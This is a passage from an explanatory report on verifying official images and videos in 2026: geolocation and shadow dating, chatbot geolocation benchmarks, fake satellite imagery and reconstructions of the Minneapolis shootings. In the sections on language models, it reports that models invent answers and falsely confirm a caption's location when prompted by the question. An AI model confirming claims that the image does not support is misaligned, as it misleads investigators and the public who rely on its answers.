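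The watermark check correctly showed that an AI tool had processed the picture, but those who concluded that the scene was invented appear to have been wrong. The strange vent shows how people find faults once they expect them. Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, which is too strong because the mark is also present when a tool edits a real photograph.

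Khanna's picture was a family snapshot, but police forces routinely blur faces and number plates too. If an officer used a chatbot to do it, the published photograph would have the same watermark as one generated entirely by AI. Blocking out the area with ordinary software, as Khanna did the second time, avoids this confusion.

### A doctored picture with no sign of AI

On 16 May 2026, after Trump's official visit to China, a Facebook user posted a fake picture of him bowing to Xi Jinping. The picture was a social media fake, not an official image. Thai PBS Verify's *Manipulated image of Donald Trump bowing to Xi Jinping in China* reports that the AI detector Hive Moderation found no evidence of AI generation. The fact-checkers then found a live broadcast of the meeting by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which the two leaders shook hands and Trump did not bow.

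Thai PBS Verify concluded that the picture was edited rather than AI-generated, but a negative result from one detector cannot distinguish between two explanations for the picture. If someone made it with conventional software, the result was correct but did not show whether the picture was real. If someone used AI to change only Trump's posture, the result was a false negative.

The fact-checkers also ran error level analysis on FotoForensics and took the red patches scattered over the whole frame as a sign of editing. Patches spread that widely do not identify an edited area, and strong edges could also produce them. The Xinhua footage was much better evidence. An investigator who had relied on Hive alone might have accepted the picture as genuine.

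## Establishing place and date

Investigators check the place and date in a caption by comparing the picture with maps, satellite images and the position of the sun. A detector cannot make this check. Investigators can often work from the published copy, because buildings and shadows remain visible after compression destroys finer traces.

### Matching a picture to a map

Geolocation often starts with a known area, such as the town in a caption, and narrows it to an exact spot, as Bellingcat described in a 2023 test republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Without a caption, the investigator has to find the area first. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* (VLMs are AI models that take pictures as well as text) describes how the reigning world champion does this. GeoGuessr is an online game in which players guess the location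 of street-level pictures. The champion, a master's student named Casapu, starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country, then turns to vegetation, landscape and architecture. In one picture, trees resembling a eucalyptus forest suggested northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia, and he correctly chose Galicia.

To confirm a candidate spot, the investigator compares features that seldom change, such as the skyline, the road layout and the signs. Objects that line up are especially useful. If a distant church tower stands directly behind the corner of a nearby building, the camera was on the line that runs through both on the map. A second aligned pair gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two cross. This method can be very precise. With the typical phone used earlier, if the building is 50 metres away and the tower 1,000 metres,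 moving one metre sideways shifts the corner about 57 pixels against the tower (3,000/50 − 3,000/1,000).

Many official images offer little to match. A police photograph of seized goods on a table may contain nothing that appears on any map.

### Dating by the sun, the weather and building work

Chronolocation often starts with a shadow. If a 2-metre post casts a 3-metre shadow on level ground, the sun's height h above the horizon satisfies tan h = 2/3, so h is about 34°. The place and date then give the time through

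sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

Here φ is the latitude, δ is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead on that date, and H is the sun's angle from its highest point of the day, which changes by 15° an hour.

For example, Minneapolis is at about 45° north, and δ is close to zero on 20 March. Then cos H is 0.555/0.707, or 0.784, and H is about 38°, which is 2 hours and 33 minutes. The sun is highest there at about 1:20 p.m. on that date, so the time is either about 10:47 a.m. or about 3:53 p.m. The shadow points north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon, so its direction shows which time is correct.

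Measuring the shadow is usually the least reliable step. Perspective distorts lengths in a photograph, so the investigator needs something of known size on the same ground, such as a road marking. If the 3-metre measurement is wrong by 10% either way, the estimated time changes by about 20 minutes.

An investigator who knows where an image was taken and the length and direction of a shadow in it can estimate the date. The estimate is always ambiguous because the sun follows nearly the same path at two times of year, for example on 20 March and in late September. It is also imprecise near the solstices, when the path shifts by less than a degree over about five weeks.

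Shadows are better at disproving a caption than at confirming it. On 24 January, the date on which federal agents shot Alex Pretti, the sun over Minneapolis rises no higher than about 26°. A 2-metre post there casts a shadow of at least 4.1 metres all day, so if a picture showed a 3-metre shadow, its caption would have the wrong date or city.

Weather records can help date a photograph. Snow on the ground can rule out a week when none fell, but an overcast sky fits thousands of days. Building work can give firm limits. If a dated satellite picture from March shows an empty plot and one from June shows a finished roof, a photograph of bare walls on that plot was taken between the two. Bellingcat used worn grass and parked vehicles in the same way to redate the Russian MH17 pictures. If several people filmed an event, investigators can also synchronise their recordings.

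### Real places with invented contents

A correct location shows only that the background is real. Someone who edits a photograph with AI usually starts from a real scene and keeps most of it, so the street, skyline and shadows may still match the claimed place and time. An investigator could have traced the version of Levy Armstrong's arrest photograph that was altered to show her weeping to the right spot in Minnesota, because the editor had changed her face and left the surroundings alone.

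During the Iran war, false satellite pictures of a damaged US naval base in Bahrain spread online. Their makers added destruction to authentic Google Earth imagery while preserving the real geography, according to anlen and Gregory (2026), in *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*. The pictures received hundreds of thousands of views before BBC Verify and others exposed them as fake. Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, adds that real satellite images later showed damage to the base, but not the damage in the fakes.

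The date is often the better test for fakes like these. An investigator who overlays such a fake on the archived picture should find the same cars in the same parking spaces, with the same shadows. A new picture would be very unlikely to match in these details, so the match would show that the fake was made from the archived one.

AI processing can also spoil the clues that investigators rely on. A tool that put the wrong logo on a bass guitar could also put the wrong name on a shop sign and lead them to the wrong town. If a chatbot has redrawn the whole frame, a missing window may be the tool's error and not a sign that the caption is false. Hills and road layouts are safer evidence than lettering in any picture that such a tool may have altered.

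### How well language models find places

Chatbots can now suggest a location in seconds. In Bellingcat's 2023 test, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard needed a great deal of prompting to give a halfway satisfactory answer, even when they received the city and date along with each photograph. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025) that the models had "improved dramatically" by April 2025, but that somebody still has to check the result.

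In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests using 25 holiday photographs by its own staff, taken on every continent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the chatbots. Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models. It dropped five photographs because it had published them in the meantime, and scored each answer from 0 to 10. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode came first and that OpenAI's newer GPT-5 was considerably worse than o4-mini-high. Shown a city street with skyscrapers, o4-mini-high named the street, while GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country.

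One of the twenty test photographs showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most of the older models recognised the country but chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort, whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. GPT-5's Pro and Thinking versions placed the beach in France. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Most of the models invented an answer at some point, and even the best sometimes confidently gave a wrong location. Twenty photographs are too few to rank models with similar scores, but enough to show that these errors occur.

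Larger tests followed. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a method and compares it with general-purpose models on several photograph collections. For two collections, the table gives the share of pictures that three of those models placed within a given distance of the true location.

| Collection and distance | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
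|---|---|---|---|
| Im2GPS3k, within 10 km | 32.6% | 31.0% | 18.5% |
| Im2GPS3k, within 200 km | 48.8% | 50.8% | 23.6% |
| Im2GPS3k, within 2,000 km | 76.7% | 80.6% | 29.2% |
| EarthWhere, within 10 km | 14.5% | 12.5% | 9.3% |
| EarthWhere, within 200 km | 26.5% | 27.8% | 11.5% |
| EarthWhere, within 2,000 km | 61.5% | 63.3% | 15.3% |

On Im2GPS3k, the typical error of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL was around 200 km. On EarthWhere it was more than 750 km, and over a third of their guesses were more than 2,000 km out, roughly the distance from Paris to Athens. Gemini's accuracy hardly rises as the allowed error grows, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer rather than a bad guess.

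Results on Im2GPS3k, the easier collection, probably overstate the models' accuracy. *Pinpoint* (2026), which presents a specialist geolocation system, notes that Im2GPS3k comes from the American photo site Flickr and leans towards English-speaking, densely populated places. It also used a collection of street-level pictures spread more evenly over the map, on which an earlier specialist method named the right country for 76.2% of pictures. That method named the right city for only 5.4%, and an investigator needs to find the street.

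*Pinpoint* and the comparison in the table tested models without a caption, but an official image nearly always has one. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models a photograph and a hint about its location, and counted an answer as correct if it named a place more specific than a city and less than 1 km from the true spot. Claude Opus 5 was correct in 52.6% of answers, Gemini Flash in 51.2%, two versions of Qwen3-VL in 32.6% and 30.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 25.0%. Part of that success came from the hint, because the hinted place was sometimes close enough to count as correct. The two most accurate models repeated the hinted place in 12.2% and 19.2% of their answers, and the smaller Qwen model did so in 42.3%.

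*GeoContext* also reports that models falsely confirm claims about location, which matters more for official images than how far off their location estimates are. A person who uploads a police photograph and asks whether it shows the street named in the caption may get a yes prompted by the question rather than the image. It is safer to remove the caption, ask where the picture might have been taken, and compare the answer with the caption.

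Dates are harder to establish than locations. In a 2025 test published by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), chatbots identified the location of news photographs more often than the date. Mistaking the place often led a model to get the date and photographer wrong too. Grok misidentified a picture of floods in Spain as Venice. Newer models may do better, but how much these errors matter depends on how people use the answer. If a chatbot suggests a street, an investigator can check on a map within minutes whether the windows match. If the investigator instead quotes the chatbot as confirmation, the location remains unchecked.

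### Copied and generated satellite pictures

All of this depends on the maps and satellite pictures being sound, and in 2026 investigators had several reasons to doubt them.

In the first days of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began at the end of February, a Hangzhou start-up called MizarVision published annotated satellite pictures of US bases. *China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* (Aris, 2026) reports that Aviation Week later confirmed that one picture showed more than a dozen American aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. But Krishna Karra, who reports on satellite data for Bloomberg, told Columbia Journalism Review that many of MizarVision's pictures were images from the American firm Maxar, now called Vantor, that had been recoloured or enlarged with AI.

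In an enlarged copy, the software may have invented the detail that distinguishes one type of aircraft from another. An investigator may also mistake a match between the copy and the Vantor picture for agreement between two satellites, when both come from one exposure. Overlaying them can reveal the shared source, because pictures from two satellites should differ in their shadows and vehicles.

The phrase "AI-enhanced" doesn't make clear whether an image's pixels were changed. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) applies it to MizarVision's automatic recognition and tagging of bases and equipment. Those tags may be wrong, but they leave the pixels unchanged, whereas enlarging an image with AI replaces them.

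On 30 July 2026 Google made false satellite pictures much easier to produce with a Google Earth feature that let users zoom in on a place, press a button and type a description of what the picture should show. Henk van Ess, an investigator and trainer, asked for refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a Gaza hospital with a bomb crater, and told NPR's Brumfiel that the tool refused nothing. 404 Media's *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images* reported his fakes the same day. NPR made a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) printed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and invited readers to tell them apart.

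Google withdrew the feature on 31 July. The company had said that every picture contained its SynthID watermark and that it blocked harmful topics. The Federation wrote that researchers quickly disproved the claim about the watermark. anlen and Gregory noted that people crop, compress and screenshot pictures within minutes.

Van Ess complained that the fakes were being made inside the tool people use to check pictures. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* quotes Google's statement that generated images never appeared in the main Google Earth view for others to see. An investigator could therefore still check a place in Google Earth as safely as before, but accepting someone else's screenshot had become riskier. The longer-lasting harm may be to trust in real pictures. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told Brumfiel that governments will now be more likely to dismiss genuine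 satellite images as fake.

Governments have also had map companies hide sites. The Federation reported in 2018 that Yandex, the Russian mapping service, had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey. Blurring is crude because it draws attention to the site, and a rival platform in another country usually shows it clearly. The Federation worries that a government could instead ask a company under its influence to use AI to make a site look ordinary, though it cites no case of this. Investigators could guard against either method by comparing platforms that answer to different governments.

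### The Planet Labs restriction

The San Francisco company Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. In the first week of the war, its pictures helped news organisations show that the US had probably carried out a strike that killed 175 people at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Pentagon at first disputed this. According to GIJN, satellite images showed that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos showed which missile it was.

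CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how the company then cut off the supply in stages. On 6 March it began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it began withholding new pictures indefinitely, backdated the change to 8 March, and said it would release pictures case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

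Planet said in March that it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. In April it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold such images, and Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet was complying. The request was voluntary. American law lets the government order a licensed satellite company to withhold images, a power known as shutter control, but according to *Blind Spots* the government has never formally used it. Vantor also restricted access, but said it was following its own policy and had received no request.

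Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepted that adversaries should not get pictures for targeting, but told CJR that a two-week delay already solved that problem. He guessed that the further restrictions came from embarrassment over what the pictures had revealed, which no official has confirmed. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any US company, and NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* found no confirmed evidence that it had used MizarVision's for targeting. Army Recognition, citing an ABC News report on US defence intelligence, asserts that it did. If MizarVision's pictures were altered Vantor images, Iran could have seen American imagery without buying any, so the security argument has some merit. But it supports a delay, and it poorly explains why restrictions reached Gaza and southern Lebanon, as Militarnyi's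 *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports from a New York Times opinion piece. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) notes that the affected areas included places where US forces are not officially stationed.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. In late November, Militarnyi called the restoration partial.

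### Other satellites, radar and time series

Investigators who lost access to Planet's images turned to other suppliers. The French company Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for one high-resolution image, according to CJR, and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany also offer images.

The European Union's Copernicus programme provides free satellite images. Its Sentinel-2 satellites take ordinary optical images with pixels at least 10 metres across, so they can show a burnt warehouse but not a missile launcher. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reported in July that the EU had agreed to a US request to delay images of the Gulf by 24 hours. The EU declared that decision void two weeks after publishing it, but Williams's *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (2026) found an unannounced 24-hour delay in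 those areas. According to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), the European Commission then conceded that it restricts some images to protect European interests, without confirming where. A day's delay hardly affects a damage survey, but it matters more in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people still dispute what happened, as the investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR.

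Radar works through cloud and at night. A Sentinel-1 satellite sends out microwaves and records how strongly each patch of ground reflects them, and a collapsed building reflects them differently from a standing one. *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* presents a Bellingcat tool that uses this difference. For each pixel, the tool calculates the range that contains 99% of the readings from the year before the war, and compares it with readings from the month after the war began. At a group of warehouses in south-west Tehran, where Sentinel-2 pictures show clear damage, the readings changed from 14 March onwards, which also gives an approximate date for the strike.

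The range is set so that about one ordinary reading in 100 falls outside it. In a district of 10,000 pixels, about 100 would look abnormal on any single pass even if nothing had happened. But a destroyed building keeps producing abnormal readings on later passes. If the errors were independent, chance would produce three abnormal readings in a row at only about one pixel in a million. Real errors are not fully independent, because floodwater or new construction can also change a pixel for weeks. An optical picture is therefore still a useful check.

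A long series of pictures is also harder to fake than a single before-and-after pair, since a forger would have to alter every archived copy. Supercluster reports that researchers have used series of Sentinel-1 images to follow the destruction of Gaza. Karra is moving towards such statistical work at Bloomberg because it can establish things that no single image shows. Other investigators combine several weak sources. The journalist Chris Osieck and colleagues studied Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran by using weather satellite data to model smoke and wind, then matching the results with geolocated social media footage.

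The Washington Post used the remaining sources to test official images from the other side. Iran, which had an obvious motive to exaggerate, had published satellite pictures of more than a hundred strikes on sites used by the US and its partners. The reporters overlaid these on the latest high-resolution Planet images they could still get, which showed the bases before much of the damage, and on newer, coarser Copernicus images. The comparisons suggested that the Iranian pictures were legitimate. In older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's pictures had not captured. In all, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have allowed a more precise count and full confidence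 that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

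## Reconstructing an event from several recordings

When several people film the same event, investigators can combine their recordings into one sequence and compare it with the official account. They save the recordings, line them up in time, place each camera on a map and follow the action from one view to the next.

### Lining up the recordings

As with still pictures, investigators save copies first. Amanda Anderson, a video journalist at the Minnesota Star Tribune, helped reconstruct the shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti by federal agents in Minneapolis in January 2026. Poynter (2026) reports that her team saved videos to its own devices, and advises reporters to download the file where they can instead of recording the screen. The person who filmed the event may still have the original file.

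Anderson arranged the clips on an editing timeline and aligned them by matching the spikes that each gunshot made in the audio. A gunshot is a good marker because it is loud and starts abruptly. A phone typically records tens of thousands of audio samples a second but only about 30 video frames, so the audio can time a moment much more precisely.

However, sound takes time to reach a camera. If someone fires a gun at time T, a camera at distance d records the bang at

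t = T + d/c

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second at 20 °C and 319 at −20 °C.

| Distance from gun to camera | Delay at 20 °C | Delay at −20 °C | Frames late, at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.03 s | 0.03 s | 1 |
| 60 m | 0.17 s | 0.19 s | 5 to 6 |
| 100 m | 0.29 s | 0.31 s | 9 |
| 1,000 m | 2.9 s | 3.1 s | about 90 |

One video of the Good shooting was filmed from roughly 200 feet (60 metres) down the road, according to Quillette (2026). If an investigator aligns its gunshots with those in a clip filmed 5 metres from the car, the two pictures will be about 0.17 seconds out of step in very cold air, because the sound took longer to reach the farther camera. A car moving at 3 metres a second travels half a metre in that time, which could be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

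Investigators can correct for the time sound takes to reach each camera by measuring the distances on a map and subtracting each delay. They can also match a movement that both cameras saw, such as a car door opening, because light arrives almost instantly. This is accurate only to about one frame, so it works well as a check on the timing from sound.

A series of shots gives another check, because if nobody moves far, the gaps between shots are the same in every recording, however far each camera is from the shooter. A bang that comes at a different point in the series in each recording is probably an echo. If all the gaps in one copy are shorter by the same proportion, somebody has sped it up. For example, footage filmed at 25 frames a second and played at 30 turns a 10-second gap into 8.3 seconds.

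Copies can also lose frames. A copy at 10 frames a second has one picture every 100 milliseconds, so it can miss a shorter event completely. If each exposure is very brief, a 20-millisecond flash has about a one in five chance of appearing in that copy, compared with three in five at 30 frames a second. A flash missing from a low-frame-rate copy may therefore still have happened.

### Placing the cameras

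Malachy Browne of the New York Times told the Reuters Institute that he plots videos, people and evidence in Google Earth and keeps a chronology. After a strike on a school in Iran, videos appeared online within about 30 minutes of each other. Once he had verified where they were filmed, he could confirm that the same initial wave of attacks had hit both the school and a military facility beside it.

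Investigators need more than one camera because a single view shows an object's direction but not its distance. A light above a rooftop may be a small flare nearby or a large explosion kilometres away. If two cameras at known locations recorded the light, lines drawn from each camera toward it cross at its position. A one-degree error in a line's direction shifts it by about 50 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres, so investigators using distant cameras can identify a district but rarely a particular field.

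If a recording captures both a flash and its bang, investigators can estimate the distance from the camera to the source by timing the delay between them, allowing roughly 3 seconds per kilometre. This works only if the microphone was beside the camera, which they cannot assume in a live broadcast.

A camera looking along a road at the back of a car cannot show whether the bumper is touching a man in front of it. A camera to one side can show this only if it is close enough. Phone video usually has about half as many pixels across as a phone photograph, which makes the focal length about 1,500 pixels. At 60 metres, a 10-centimetre gap between the car and the man would be 2.5 pixels wide (1,500 × 0.1 / 60), and compression could easily hide it.

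The investigator then follows each person through the aligned views, switching to another angle when one is blocked. *What We Know About Claim Alex Pretti, Was Disarmed* (Duke, 2026) gives an example from the Pretti shooting. In the first widely shared video, an agent in a grey coat reaches down and stands up with something in his right hand that could be a handgun. A later video, filmed from further to the left, shows the object more clearly as he walks away.

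### Why several recordings are hard to fake

A single convincing video is now easy to make. A Poynter writer used OpenAI's video generator Sora to produce a realistic doorbell-camera clip of a masked assailant in a few minutes. A doorbell camera often provides the only record of an event, so there may be no other evidence to contradict a fake clip.

Several videos of the same event are much harder to fake than one, because every pair has to match in the timing of each sound, where each person stood, what blocked each camera's view and which way the shadows fell. With n recordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five recordings make 10 pairs and six make 15. A forger adding a gun to someone's hand would have to draw it correctly from every angle, and could not alter the copies that strangers had already saved or had not yet posted. *A minute-by-minute timeline of the fatal shooting of Alex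 Pretti* (Vinick, Looft and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least five bystanders filmed that encounter on their phones.

Agreement between recordings protects against fakery only if different people made them. Someone could build one three-dimensional scene in software and film it with several virtual cameras, and all the views would agree. Investigators therefore need to find out who filmed each clip. Loreben Tuquero, a PolitiFact reporter, told Poynter that searching for the original poster can reveal whether that account has a history of dubious posts. Reposted copies of one clip count as a single view, and agreement between cameras does not verify anything that none of them recorded.

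### The shooting of Renee Good

Jonathan Ross, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent, shot Good in her car on 7 January 2026. That day President Trump wrote that she "ran over the ICE Officer, who seems to have shot her in self-defense", according to Reuters. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem called Good's actions domestic terrorism, The Intercept (2026) reported. Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey said he had watched the video and did not believe the claim of self-defence.

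The New York Times published its first analysis the next day. According to a summary on the research site beSpacific, the Times used footage from three camera angles, in which the car appears to be turning away from the agent as he opens fire. On 9 January, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that four verified videos clearly contradicted the claims that Good had "weaponized her vehicle" or tried to kill officers.

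Ross had been filming with his own phone, and Alpha News, a Minnesota outlet, published the 48-second video on 9 January. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *New video shows shooting from ICE agent's perspective* (2026), a Homeland Security spokeswoman wrote that it corroborated what the department had said all along. But the phone was pointing at Good, so the video showed little about how far Ross stood from the car.

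Synchronising the videos showed Renee Good's steering and Ross's position together, which no single view did. House Oversight Democrats cite a second Times video analysis, dated 15 January. GoTranscript's *NYT Video Sync Reframes Moments Before Renee Good Shooting* transcribes part of the Times' reconstruction. In the video from Ross's phone, Good looks down, shifts into drive and begins turning right, away from him. A high camera shows where Ross was at the same moment, filming with one arm and starting to raise the other. Other cameras show another agent reaching into the car while its front tyre spins.

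It was harder to tell whether the car touched Ross. Reuters found that it appeared to, but could not determine exactly how. The Quillette essay, by a writer with years of experience analysing video, argues that even combined, the early videos did not give the complete picture, yet people quickly treated each one as decisive. It quotes an X user who announced on the day of the shooting that a new angle showed Good "CLEARLY hitting the agent".

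The objection is reasonable about the contact, which lasted a fraction of a second, so a few pixels could determine whether a video shows it. But it does not support Trump's version. The essay itself says that the car appears to push Ross slightly in the distant video, which is very different from running him over.

The Star Tribune also analysed the shooting frame by frame. Its journalists debated whether they could report that Ross had left the scene. They recognised his haircut in several videos but lost sight of him for a few frames between clips, Poynter reports, so they did not publish the claim. A few frames last only about a tenth of a second at normal speed, but this gap fell between two recordings, so the claim also depended on aligning them correctly and on no other agent having a similar haircut. The caution was sensible, particularly since internet users had already attached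 an innocent man's name to an AI-generated picture of Ross's face.

### The shooting of Alex Pretti

Border Patrol agents shot Pretti on 24 January 2026. Within hours, the Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him, according to the FactCheck.org article *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026). Noem accused him of domestic terrorism.

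Bellingcat began publishing findings the same day. Eliot Higgins told Columbia Journalism Review that the group chose not to wait 24 hours for a finished article because it expected the government to make false statements and wanted to pre-empt them. Raw Story's *Victim disarmed 'before first shot was fired' in latest agent-involved killing* relayed the early findings that an agent appeared to have taken Pretti's gun before the first shot, and that agents fired at least ten shots, most of them after a pause. The Daily Beast reported that Bellingcat synchronised the footage on a single timeline.

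Investigators who expect one side to lie may not look hard enough for evidence in its favour. Bellingcat's best safeguard was to publish the synchronised videos, so that anyone could check the order of events. The Times rarely runs this kind of work under a single byline, partly to guard against confirmation bias. It published its first analysis on the day of the shooting and several more within days. Its team relied on six bystander videos and collected about a dozen others of what happened before and after. The videos showed Pretti holding a phone, not brandishing a weapon.

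Other newsrooms reached the same conclusion. The Star Tribune and the Guardian verified videos in which Pretti holds what appears to be a phone just before agents tackle him. ABC News built its timeline from five videos. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE and BBC Verify checked different angles, according to EBU Spotlight's *Video verification at the heart of the U.S. ‘inflection point’*. AI-enhanced stills of the shooting were circulating by then, but these teams worked from the videos.

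The order of events was clear partly because the gap between them was long. Duke examined a claim that the agent took the gun about two seconds before another agent started shooting. Two seconds is 60 frames at 30 frames per second, and about ten times as long as sound takes to reach a camera 60 metres away, so an alignment error of a few frames could not have reversed the order.

The videos establish less about what the agents believed. In the Associated Press report *Trump White House says the latest Minnesota shooting victim had a gun*, Fingerhut (2026) found it unclear what a shout of "gun" during the struggle referred to. An agent who heard the shout but did not see his colleague take the weapon might have thought Pretti still had it. That could matter in a criminal case, but it does not support the department's claim that Pretti had approached officers with the gun.

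Within days, a preliminary government review departed from the official account. Bustillo (2026) described it on 29 January in *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's death*. The review recorded the officers' statement that Pretti had resisted arrest before two of them shot him, but did not mention him attacking anyone. EBU Spotlight reported that the administration had signalled a possible change of course in Minnesota.

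Noem later said she did not have all the information when she called Pretti a terrorist, but she repeatedly refused to retract the statement or apologise, according to ABC News' *Alex Pretti's parents seek answers from federal government* (2026). She lost her post days after a Senate hearing in March where she was asked about the shooting.

The criminal inquiries moved much more slowly than the video analysis. Federal officials removed state investigators from the Good case (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Does Mary Moriarty have a path to prosecute ICE agent?*). On 13 July the county attorney, Mary Moriarty, announced that federal officials had handed over hard drives of withheld evidence on both shootings (Wermus, 2026, *Metro Surge shootings*). The decision on charges was still pending on 19 September (Sledge, 2026, *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti’s Killers Looms*). Good's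 family sued the government on 1 October (KXXV, 2026, *Renee Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing*). By 27 October nobody had been charged over Pretti's death.

### The Al-Ahli hospital explosion

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion struck the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Early reports gave a death toll in the hundreds. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli strike, and outlets including the New York Times and CNN cited its statement. Israel blamed a misfired rocket from the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which denied responsibility. Visual investigation teams then analysed footage of the explosion. Columbia Journalism Review reports that some of their findings contradicted one another and that several were inaccurate or inconclusive.

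Much of the disagreement concerned an object in the sky, which a live Al Jazeera broadcast showed flaring and disappearing shortly before the explosion at the hospital. On 21 October the Associated Press, CNN and the Wall Street Journal published analyses that treated the object as a rocket from Gaza that had failed in flight. Three days later the Times compared the broadcast with recordings from other places and concluded that the object was a missile launched from Israel, which had exploded about two miles from the hospital and probably had nothing to do with the blast. This finding removed one piece of evidence for the Israeli account but did not establish who was responsible.

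Browne, whose team did that work, told Columbia Journalism Review that the analysis needed specialised attention and the original footage. An analyst whose copy has lost the brief flash of a missile detonating in mid-air may wrongly link the light's disappearance to the next explosion on the ground. Altered speed or missing frames also make it harder to align the broadcasts, as the Times had to do to reach its conclusion. Browne is defending his own newsroom's analysis, but his technical point is correct.

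Several outlets amended or annotated their work:

- The New York Times added an editors' note on 23 October 2023, which said that its early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas. The note concerned its first news reports and not the later video analysis.
- The BBC said that one of its correspondents had been wrong to speculate on air about the cause.
- The Associated Press published a new analysis in November 2023 that ruled out the widely cited Al Jazeera video as evidence of what hit the hospital, though it still considered a rocket from Gaza the likeliest cause.

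Responsibility remains disputed. In November 2023 Human Rights Watch concluded that the evidence pointed to a type of rocket-propelled munition that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, and called for a full investigation. Forensic Architecture has challenged the Israeli account and argued that marks at the site suggested the munition came from the direction of Israel. A misfired rocket from Gaza has more support among the published analyses, but none settled the matter by examining identified fragments of the munition. In 2026 Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the videos could not show who was responsible.

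### Why the results differed

At least five people filmed the Pretti shooting at close range in daylight, and the disputed action happened in view of their cameras. The Al-Ahli explosion happened in the dark, and most of the close-range clips showed the fire and the wounded afterward. More clips of the fire would have helped to measure the damage but not to trace the munition. The footage of the Good shooting falls between the two, because it shows the car's direction clearly but the moment of contact poorly.

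The teams in Minneapolis could also get better files, because they saved copies as people posted them and local reporters could look for the people who had filmed. At Al-Ahli, outsiders depended heavily on broadcast footage and reposted clips from a besieged territory, and they could not easily visit the site or collect fragments.

The two events also required different expertise. Once someone has lined up the Pretti videos, an ordinary viewer can see that an agent walks away with the gun before the shooting starts. An analyst interpreting a distant light over Gaza has to know how rockets and interceptors behave and how to work out sight lines from camera positions. Browne told the Reuters Institute that he had seen people in major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they did not fully understand this kind of analysis. Few local newsrooms are equipped even for forensic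 video studies like the Minneapolis work, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Republic.

Time pressure was intense in both cases, so it alone cannot explain the difference. Bellingcat published its Pretti findings within hours, and later work supported them. The first visual analyses of the Al-Ahli explosion appeared within a day or two. The Associated Press published its analysis after four days and still revised it about a month later. Working quickly is riskier when the evidence is thin, because an early guess about an ambiguous light can seem as certain as an early observation of a man holding a phone.

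## How often investigators, lay viewers and chatbots misjudge images

Nobody knows whether visual investigations more often turn out like the Pretti reconstructions or like the early analyses of the Al-Ahli explosion.

People can misjudge an image by calling an altered picture real or a real one altered, by mistaking the place, date or event in a genuine picture, or by misidentifying a person. Most research measures only the first kind of error.

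### Why the field has no overall error rate

To calculate an error rate, somebody has to count all the verdicts and know which were wrong, and nobody keeps that count. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and volunteers publish separately, and they often publish nothing when an image turns out to be sound. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of news outlets' AI mistakes for the trade magazine Press Gazette, but calculating a rate would also require the number of stories published.

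Analyses also often can't be graded because the truth stays unsettled. Responsibility for the Al-Ahli explosion is still disputed, so nobody can grade every analysis of it. The analyses of the Epstein video could be graded only because the government later released the FBI's account of how it was made. Cases settled in this way are not a random sample.

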